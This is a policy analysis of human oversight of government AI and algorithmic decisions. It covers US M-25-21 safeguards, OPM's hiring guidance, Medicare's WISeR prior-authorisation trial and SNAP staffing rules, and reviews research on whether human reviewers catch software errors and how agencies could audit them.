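The Government of Canada launched a public register of its AI systems in November 2025. It lists 409 systems, but this number is not directly comparable with the number of impact assessments, because many uses of AI involve no decision about a person. The government compiled this early version from existing sources, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so it would omit any system that those sources did not mention. A second version is due by the end of 2026. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems and argue that the register itself shapes the limits of accountability.

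Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences, though the Board's general rules on compliance would presumably still apply. Neither text invalidates a decision because the department skipped its assessment, so a Canadian who discovers that an unassessed system was used in refusing her application would still have to persuade a court that the officer's decision was unfair or unreasonable. In France, by contrast, a decision is void if the agency conceals its use of an algorithm.

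## United States federal rules for high-impact AI

The US federal rules classify each use of AI as either high-impact or not, without levels like Canada's. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 3 April 2025 and usually called M-25-21, defines the category. An agency must apply seven safeguards to each use it classifies as high-impact, but none of them is required for other uses.

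### A principal basis

AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including people's civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and their access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. The word "a" means that a decision can have more than one principal basis. A use can be high-impact even if an official reviews every case. AI can also play a part in a serious decision without being a principal basis for it.

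Suppose a federal agency lends money to farmers after floods. A model gives Denise's application a repayment score of 38 out of 100, and a loan officer refuses the loan. The score was a principal basis for the refusal if the officer refused because it was under 40, but not if the reason was that Denise bought the farm after the flood and the statute excludes new owners. However, the agency has to classify its use of the model as a whole before it knows how officers will treat the score.

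M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list includes decisions on loans like Denise's, decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, penalties in benefit programmes, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, identification of criminal suspects, and detection of fraud against government services. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official documents why the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision or action and notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons.

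Like the EU's AI Act, M-25-21 does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a simple comparison of records like HMRC's. Its safeguards also do not apply to the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

### Seven safeguards and the ways around them

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in practice
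2. complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the official accepting the risk signs
3. monitor the AI for harmful effects, including effects that may break privacy or civil rights law
4. train and assess the staff who use its output
5. provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable to limit serious harm
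6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The signature in the second safeguard makes a named official responsible for each system. As in Canada, that official may not be the one with legal power over Denise's loan. None of the seven safeguards requires the agency to tell Denise that it used AI, which makes the right to appeal less useful to her. She also could not sue directly to enforce the safeguards, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public.

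Agencies had 365 days to put the safeguards in place, then had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. There are two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies it, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year.

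M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. It kept many of the earlier safeguards, according to Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The emphasis changed more than the safeguards did. According to Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*, the previous administration wanted Chief AI Officers to ensure responsible use, while the White House now describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". The officers responsible for promoting AI also decide whether to exempt it from the safeguards.

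### What agencies had done by April 2026

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the lists of AI uses they publish.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the safeguards for all 90 high-impact uses in operation; withdrew four others |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
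| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review |
| State | Retired one use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses in operation |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply and no updated list |

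Veterans Affairs has the strongest record here, since its 90 uses include tools that help doctors read the results of colonoscopies and breast examinations. Even so, a completed list entry shows only that the department reported a safeguard. The five departments that published no update may still have met the deadline, because M-25-21 required them to document the safeguards and be ready to report to the budget office, but outsiders had no way to check. Homeland Security, which had been through a long partial shutdown, was using an app called Mobile Fortify that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces.

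The Energy Department's reclassifications covered two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency's covered a records system. These changes seem fairly harmless, since most uses of an office assistant affect nobody's rights. But the humanities grants case centred on a general chatbot, so an agency should classify what its staff do with a product rather than the product itself.

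Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses in total and varied substantially in how many they labelled high-impact.

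### When an official's review removes the label

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026), the government's personnel office, OPM, gave its own interpretation of "principal basis". OPM wanted agencies to use more AI in hiring and thought some were being too cautious. In its view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's own work then justifies the decision.

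OPM added that human oversight alone is not enough. It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve the AI's outputs without looking at the underlying record, the use is high-impact whatever the written procedure requires. The same is true if an official rejects a candidate for reasons that merely repeat the AI's. OPM developed these views in consultation with the budget office, and they cover only hiring. But the same definition applies to benefits and loans, so other agencies could easily adopt the reasoning.

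In Denise's case, the test would favour a loan officer who reads the accounts and writes that the farm lost money in three of the last five years, because Denise can check and dispute that reason. Writing "poor repayment prospects" only puts the score into words. If the agency can get a reason that applicants can check and dispute into every file, it has what the safeguards are largely meant to secure, and it can fairly say that the officer decided.

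Real review uses up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 job applications and each takes 15 minutes to read properly, for a total of 250 hours. If officials instead spend three minutes on an AI summary of each application, they save 200 hours, but only because they don't read the applications. OPM expects the official to review the entire package. An agency that wants both the exemption and the 200 hours has a strong incentive to describe three minutes with a summary as an independent review.

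The exemption also removes several of the checks that could expose this. Once an agency classes its hiring tool as not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires it to test the tool in advance, assess its impact or monitor it. OPM partly makes up for this by asking agencies to sample the results for accuracy, especially where a candidate would be rejected, and to reconsider the classification if audits show that the review is not working as documented. However, the agency itself decides the classification, and OPM supplies model wording with a box to tick for "not high-impact". The official filling it in must describe the facts of the workflow, but it is easy to write a good description even if the practice differs.

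OPM is most lenient about scoring. AI that rates and ranks candidates does not count as a principal basis for the decision if each score can be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers, and an official confirms it. The official may check how the AI derived the score "in summary form". This could catch an arithmetic error, but an official who reads only a summary is unlikely to notice that the AI misinterpreted an unusual career history.

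Someone investigating a decision later would want to compare the official's reasons with the AI's output. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that some AI material counts as an "intermediary" record, which an agency may destroy once it has created the next record. OPM wants every hiring action to stay documented and auditable. To make that documentation useful, agencies should keep the AI's summary and score alongside the official's reasons, even where the records rules would let them delete the earlier record.

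Software can also limit an official who does read everything. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a program that examiners must use for initial decisions on Social Security disability claims. It leads them through a fixed series of screens and generates the official explanation that courts later see. If the program omits a line of reasoning that the law allows, neither the claimant nor a judge can tell. Talbert also describes an immigration tool from which officials removed the option to recommend release. One study estimated that this change halved releases. If tools like these follow only rules written by people, M-25-21 does not cover them.

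Anex-Ries found OPM's guidance generally helpful but worried about this part. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, he said agencies had often concluded that a tool was not high-impact because it did not directly make the decision, even though such a tool can greatly affect the outcome. OPM's test is a sound way to describe who decided, but before an agency drops the safeguards on that basis, it should have to show, from a sample of real files, that its officials depart from the AI when it is wrong.

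### Medicare's trial of AI screening

The Department of Health and Human Services, one of the five that had posted no update in April, is running a large test of human review in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 the department's Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

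CMS had good reason to look at some of these. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health research group KFF showing that average spending on a skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Needless surgery can also injure patients.

Under Medicare's WISeR model, a doctor sends a request for approval and the medical records to the private technology company assigned to the state, which normally has 72 hours to answer. The company's software can approve a request by itself. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

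M-25-21 covers AI that contractors use on an agency's behalf, and its list of presumed high-impact uses includes allocating care in public insurance. CMS could use OPM's reasoning to argue that WISeR's refusals are not high-impact because a clinician independently reviews them. That argument would not cover approvals the software makes alone, so the safeguards should apply to WISeR as a whole.

### Paid when Medicare does not pay

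The companies earn a percentage of the money Medicare saves. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the calculation. CMS counts the requests that never led to a paid claim and multiplies them by the average payment for that treatment in the region over the previous 12 months. It then subtracts the share of claims that Medicare would have refused anyway.

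Suppose the average payment for a procedure is $10,000 and Medicare used to refuse 3 per cent of claims. Each refusal then counts as a saving of $9,700. If the company's share were 10 per cent, it would earn $970 for each refusal and nothing for each approval.

CMS built in several safeguards. The company loses the $970 if the doctor resubmits the request successfully, or treats the patient and wins an appeal against the refusal to pay. The company also bears the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS audits its decisions and can remove it from the trial for too many mistakes. CMS also pays companies less if they score poorly for accuracy and speed, but EFF, a digital-rights group that sued to obtain the programme's records, found that the reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, a company with a poor score would still get at least $873 for each refusal that stood.

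The main financial penalty for a wrong refusal therefore depends on the patient's doctor persisting. The appeal comes too late for many patients, because they can only appeal a denied claim, and there is no claim until someone has provided the treatment. A patient who cannot risk a $10,000 bill can ask her doctor to resubmit, but if she gives up, the company keeps its money. The clinician who reviews her refusal works for this company. These rules don't show that clinicians refuse treatment for the money, but few people would design an independent review this way.

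### Results so far

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) reports that in the first months, between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The records EFF obtained include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit.

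The individual cases in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* are more worrying than a high refusal rate, which could mean that the companies were finding a great deal of waste. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the spinal procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspected that AI had invented these details, while the head of the company handling Oklahoma's requests said he had not heard of any such errors. A tired clinician could have made the same mistakes. Either way, if the companies followed the rule, a clinician reviewed and approved both refusals.

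The rule also lets software influence a refusal without making one. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes the Texas company as saying that it never uses its technology to deny care, only to automate approvals. Officials there estimated that 62 per cent of requests succeeded at the first attempt. As with Canada's permit tools, a reviewer who receives only the requests that software did not approve may start out expecting to refuse them.

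The best evidence on the programme's effects comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted treatments by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that treatments outside the programme did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the falls. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed by the backlogs, so the 2027 figures will be more informative.

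CMS could learn more by having outside clinicians decide a random sample of refused requests without seeing the software's output or the company's decision. If the outside clinicians approve many of these requests, the companies' clinicians are not providing much protection.

Congress may end the WISeR trial early. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending money on it, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). In early December KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* still listed the trial among the administration's current measures.

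### Who may decide a food stamp claim

M-25-21 does not bind the states, which run many federally funded benefits. In SNAP, formerly food stamps, a much older kind of rule protects human decisions. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the program, the statute and regulations require states to use merit-system staff, meaning public employees hired under civil service rules, to certify households. Certification includes interviewing applicants, deciding whether they qualify and for how much, and making changes that may affect their benefits. The agency saw systemic failures where states gave parts of this work to private contractors.

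The rule was aimed at contractors, but it also limits software. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes what states have been allowed to automate. In Georgia, a program fills in a renewal form and flags mismatches, and a public employee decides whether to renew. In Illinois, software can process a household's regular report without an employee if nothing has changed, but reports with changes go to an employee. A state that wants to use machine learning must first get federal approval and explain how it would audit the software's individual actions if someone appeals.

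Texas automates the most among these examples. If records from two agencies exactly match those of a person living alone and show that she has died, software updates her case and sends a notice of adverse action. This involves little judgement, but a living person wrongly recorded as dead would receive the notice before any employee looked at her file.

The merit-staff rule was still in force in May 2026, but the administration was reconsidering it. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service said in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) that it was reviewing how the statute fits with new OPM guidance that gives states more freedom over staffing. In the meantime, it invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify households. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, objected to a House farm bill that would let contractors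 do this work generally, without treating the switch as a major change that needs federal review.

The merit-staff rule is cruder than the principal-basis test but much easier to check. It does not require the public employee who certifies a household to read the file, and she can approve a computer's result as carelessly as anyone else, as Citron found in Colorado. But an auditor can establish who employs her without working out how she reached her decision. The rule also keeps the decision away from firms that might profit from a refusal. Even the farm bill would prohibit explicitly rewarding contractors for delaying or denying food stamps, whereas WISeR's contractors are paid only for requests that Medicare does not end up paying for.

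## Whether human reviewers catch errors, and how to test it

Most of the rules in the preceding chapters rely on the official who checks a computer's result to notice when it is wrong. Studies in laboratories, employment offices and child protection agencies have found that reviewers miss many errors and add some of their own, but that in some settings they have protected people from bad software. An agency can test how good its own reviewers are, but the figure it is most likely to have, the share of results they change, is a poor measure of this.

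### Green's case against oversight policies

The best-known criticism of the assumption that human reviewers catch errors is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, an American scholar of technology policy, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

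Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently override risk assessment tools, but often to detain defendants whom the tools recommended releasing. They have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Many policies call for explanations of how the software reached its recommendations, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

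Part of the problem is that an agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this mismatch in 1983. Green thinks spotting bad predictions is harder than making a prediction from scratch.

Green also argues that oversight policies encourage leaders to blame the human reviewer when software fails, even if they praised its accuracy when they bought it. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

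Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, Green would ban outright. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
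| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the plan relies on people to oversee the software, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can do it. This evidence would come first from cheap trials with members of the public, then from trials with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and approve or reject it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff use the algorithm.

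The case for requiring this evidence before launch is strong. The Australian government had no comparable evidence when it removed the override from its aged care tool. But when an algorithm ignores a relevant factor, Green proposes adding the factor or no longer using the algorithm, and this works only for factors that somebody can foresee. No city would have thought to code the ferry that raised the cost of Jonas's flood repairs. Someone still has to be able to depart from the algorithm's result in such a case.

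Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge has no document that proves such a prediction wrong, whereas a benefits officer can often see from a payslip in the file that an income figure is false. The evidence may therefore understate how often officers catch plain errors of fact, provided they can see the payslip.

### Following advice selectively

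Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias, or excessive trust in machines, more directly in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide about a teacher's future after seeing a prediction that the teacher would perform poorly and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than the others, either in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

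The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a commonly stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination. In a separate survey experiment, 124 police officers also showed no general automation bias, but they tended to favour advice that confirmed their own judgement.

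These findings complicate Citron's explanation of why caseworkers approved so many wrong results, but they are less reassuring than they seem. The Dutch design compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert. A participant who believed both too easily would have shown no automation bias by this measure, yet an official who did the same could still uphold wrong refusals. Selective adherence also means that reviewers could correct errors for some groups but not others, which an average across all claimants would hide.

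### Clerks who rarely changed a profile

Disagreeing with the computer had no downside for participants in these experiments, but it did for clerks in Poland's employment offices. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using their personal details and their answers in an interview with a clerk. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile.

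Staff at Polish job centres overrode the computer's profiling of unemployed people in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

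The low figure does not prove the clerks failed. If the computer had chosen the right profile 99 times in 100, good reviewers would have changed very few. A clerk who disagreed might also have influenced the result by recording an answer differently, which would not have counted as a change. The explanations are stronger evidence of failure, since a clerk who fears her supervisor may confirm a profile she thinks is wrong. *How context matters* (2025), an article about frontline staff who oversee automated welfare decisions, notes that earlier research concentrated on the staff's cognitive limitations. The Polish case suggests that researchers should pay at least as much attention to workloads and managers.

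### Influence without obedience

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

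A third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

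Yet the discriminatory AI still changed their choices. Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women, while those who saw the generic AI's recommendations favoured men. Anyone who counted only how often these professionals rejected the AI's advice would have missed this reversal and concluded that they were effectively limiting its influence.

The professionals chose between two strangers on six characteristics, with no file to investigate and no statute to apply, so their task was very different from deciding a benefit claim. But some of what 13 of them said in interviews probably applies to officials too. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*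 (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Child protection workers who caught bad scores

Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a child at risk there, a tool scores the family and a worker decides whether to investigate. A technical fault temporarily made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied the workers' responses in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the tool sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Green, who is sceptical of oversight in general, accepts that these workers overrode many of the tool's errors.

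The workers could compare the score with what the caller had alleged and with the family's records. This supports the idea that reviewers can catch errors when they have independent evidence. It is also unusually good evidence about real work, since nobody had told the workers they were in a test.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a later field experiment that compared child protection workers who had an algorithm's support with workers who did not. With the support, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent, and the workers prevented about two thirds of the most extreme cases of harm. The experiment shows that the tool helped the workers, but not that the workers improved on the tool, because there was no group of families for whom the tool decided alone. The agency could not lawfully have included such a group, since the law requires it to investigate some reports that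 the algorithm rates as low risk.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. A moderate error in a mid-range score may therefore do little damage, but an error that pushes an ordinary family to the top of the scale is far more dangerous. An agency testing its reviewers should include errors of this second kind.

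Wider research helps explain why Allegheny's workers succeeded where others failed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people, but when people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

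A reviewer is most useful when she knows something the software does not. If she sees only the figures the software has already used, she will probably do harm by second-guessing its arithmetic. But if she can telephone Ana, the cleaner whose back pay looked like a month's income, she can correct a mistake the software could not have found from its own data. The law may require an official to decide even where software would be more accurate, and the agency then has to make the official and the software work together as well as it can.

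### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 500 are wrong. Officials review them all before any letter goes out. They reverse 200 of the wrong refusals (40 per cent) and 95 of the 9,500 correct ones (1 per cent). That makes 295 reversals, an override rate of just under 3 per cent.

If the officials reversed 295 refusals at random, without opening any files, they would correct about 15 errors, because one refusal in 20 is wrong.

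| | Officials who review | Random reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 200 | about 15 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 95 | about 280 |
| Total changes | 295 | 295 |
| Override rate | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| Wrong refusals remaining | 300 | about 485 |

The two offices have the same override rate, so an auditor who has only that rate cannot tell them apart. But about 185 more people keep a benefit they are entitled to when the officials review the files.

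Human reviewers can do worse than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. An office whose reviewers behaved this way could have a reasonable override rate and still be correcting the wrong cases.

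A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If the agency improves its software so that only 50 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, officials who review just as well as before will correct 20 of them and reverse about 100 correct refusals. The rate falls from 2.95 to about 1.2 per cent, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the officials had stopped paying attention.

Green notes that European and British data protection guidance suggests a decision may count as solely automated if human reviewers agree with the software too often. An agency that responded by setting a target for disagreement could meet it by reversing a few hundred decisions at random. Its reviewers would then look more independent, but its decisions would be worse.

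The rate is still worth collecting because it helps auditors decide where to look. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of contested cases would need an explanation, as would a rate that differs sharply between regions or demographic groups. In either case, an auditor would then have to read the files to find the cause.

### Whether an official can really say no

Before testing how well officials catch errors, an agency should check that they can act on what they find. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's federal information security office and its academic partners, adopts four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed. An overseer needs enough knowledge of the system, the power to change what happens, control over her own actions, and suitable motives. An agency can turn these fairly abstract conditions into things an auditor can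 inspect.

An official's power to depart from the software depends partly on law, so the auditor reads the statute and the delegation to see whether the official may grant the claim as well as refuse it. She then needs to check that the power works in practice. She can create a dummy claim that the software refuses, ask an ordinary caseworker to reverse the refusal, and follow the claim until the system would release the money. In the Australian jobseeker system, she would have found no step at which to stop the cancellation. In the aged care system, she would have found an override button, so she would also have had to read the manual and the Rules that restricted its use.

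A public description of the process cannot replace such a check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. The city's public register of algorithms describes the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. In workshops and interviews with eight people, including city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, the researchers identified hazards that they could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful denial of benefits and claimants' inability to contest a wrong decision. The study was small and did not measure how often either happened.

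To check whether caseworkers can see the evidence they need, the auditor can take 50 past cases in which a tribunal or an internal review found an error, and open each one on the caseworker's screen. If the evidence that settled the appeal, such as a payslip, was never visible there, the caseworker could not have caught the error by reading the file more carefully. The auditor should also ask whether caseworkers may telephone the claimant or request a missing record before deciding.

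The time officials spend on a file is easier to measure, because most case management software records when a user opens it, which documents she views and when she decides. The auditor can have a few experienced officials decide a sample of files carefully and compare their times with those in everyday work. If a careful decision takes 20 minutes and the typical official spends three, she is almost certainly relying on the software's summary. A long time is weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the official does something else. The auditor should therefore also check whether complicated files take longer than simple ones. If every file takes about three minutes, officials aren't reading the difficult ones in full.

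### The price of disagreeing

Officials who have the power and the time to disagree with an AI system may still find that doing so hurts their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding carry "no career cost under a throughput metric", meaning a target for the number of cases handled. Suppose an official can confirm a refusal in 5 minutes but needs 25 to reverse it, because she has to fill in a form and get a supervisor's signature. In the extra 20 minutes, she could have confirmed four other refusals. If she reverses five refusals a day, she finishes 20 fewer files than a colleague who confirms everything, and she will look slow at her annual appraisal.

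An auditor can use the software's records to calculate the burden of disagreeing with it, then check whether officials who often disagree get worse appraisals or lose out on promotion. She should also interview staff in confidence, because some pressure leaves no trace in the case files. In the humanities grants dispute, the evidence of pressure was in emails. Ditz and colleagues treat a threat from another person as a loss of the overseer's self-control, because her actions are then no longer really her own.

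Many agencies require officials to give reasons for departing from the software's advice, and some also require a supervisor's approval. Written reasons discourage arbitrary or prejudiced overrides, like those of the American judges in Green's survey, and help the agency find faults in the software. But if only departures need reasons, agreeing is always easier, and a tired official with 30 files left will tend to agree.

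*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a sentencing system in which a human decided every case and the state counted how often sentences complied with the guidelines. Nobody had to justify choosing between prison and an alternative when the guidelines permitted both, so outsiders could only count the decisions, not assess them. The paper argues that a decision-maker should justify following a recommendation as well as departing from it.

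For benefits, the official's written reason could be quite short. An official who confirms a refusal might have to name the document that proves the claimant's income, and one who reverses it might have to name the document that disproves the software's figure, so both decisions would take about the same work. The obvious risk is that officials will submit boilerplate, and software can now write a plausible reason in a second. An auditor can look for reasons that would fit any claimant, or that cite a document the official never opened.

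The timing of the reasons also matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research by Lerner and Tetlock showing that people are more likely to rationalise when they have to justify a decision they have already made than when they know in advance that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

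An agency could test this on a sample of files by having the official record her own view before she sees the software's result and makes the final decision. The agency then learns how often she changes her mind after seeing the result, and whether the change is for the better. If she would have granted 50 claims but refused 45 of them after seeing the software's result, the software is largely deciding those claims. A sample is more realistic than testing every file, which would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

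Motivation also fades when the work is dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. A better interface made the work more stimulating by letting them filter conversations and share findings, but they still doubted whether they were making a difference. The study was very small, and nobody's income depended on the tutors' work. Still, a caseworker who reports the same software fault every week and never hears back will probably stop reporting it. An auditor can pick ten reported faults and find out what the agency did about each.

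### Planting errors

An official can pass all these checks and still miss most errors. The most direct way to find out is to give her files with known errors and see how many she catches. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

The agency in the worked example could mix 100 wrong refusals into the year's 10,000 files. Officials who catch 40 per cent of errors would usually reverse between 30 and 50 of these, while officials who reverse files at random would reverse about three. The test would therefore distinguish the two offices, even though they had the same override rate. The agency should also plant some correct refusals, because an official who reversed everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

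The files planted with deliberate errors should look like ordinary work. Copies of old cases with changed names are better than invented ones, and each needs the documents a real claimant would have sent. Planted files should be rare, because officials who expect an error in every third file will read more carefully than usual. Adding 100 to 10,000 real files barely changes how often an official meets an error. The system must stop any decision on a planted file before it sends a letter or changes a payment, and no real claimant's case should ever carry a deliberate mistake.

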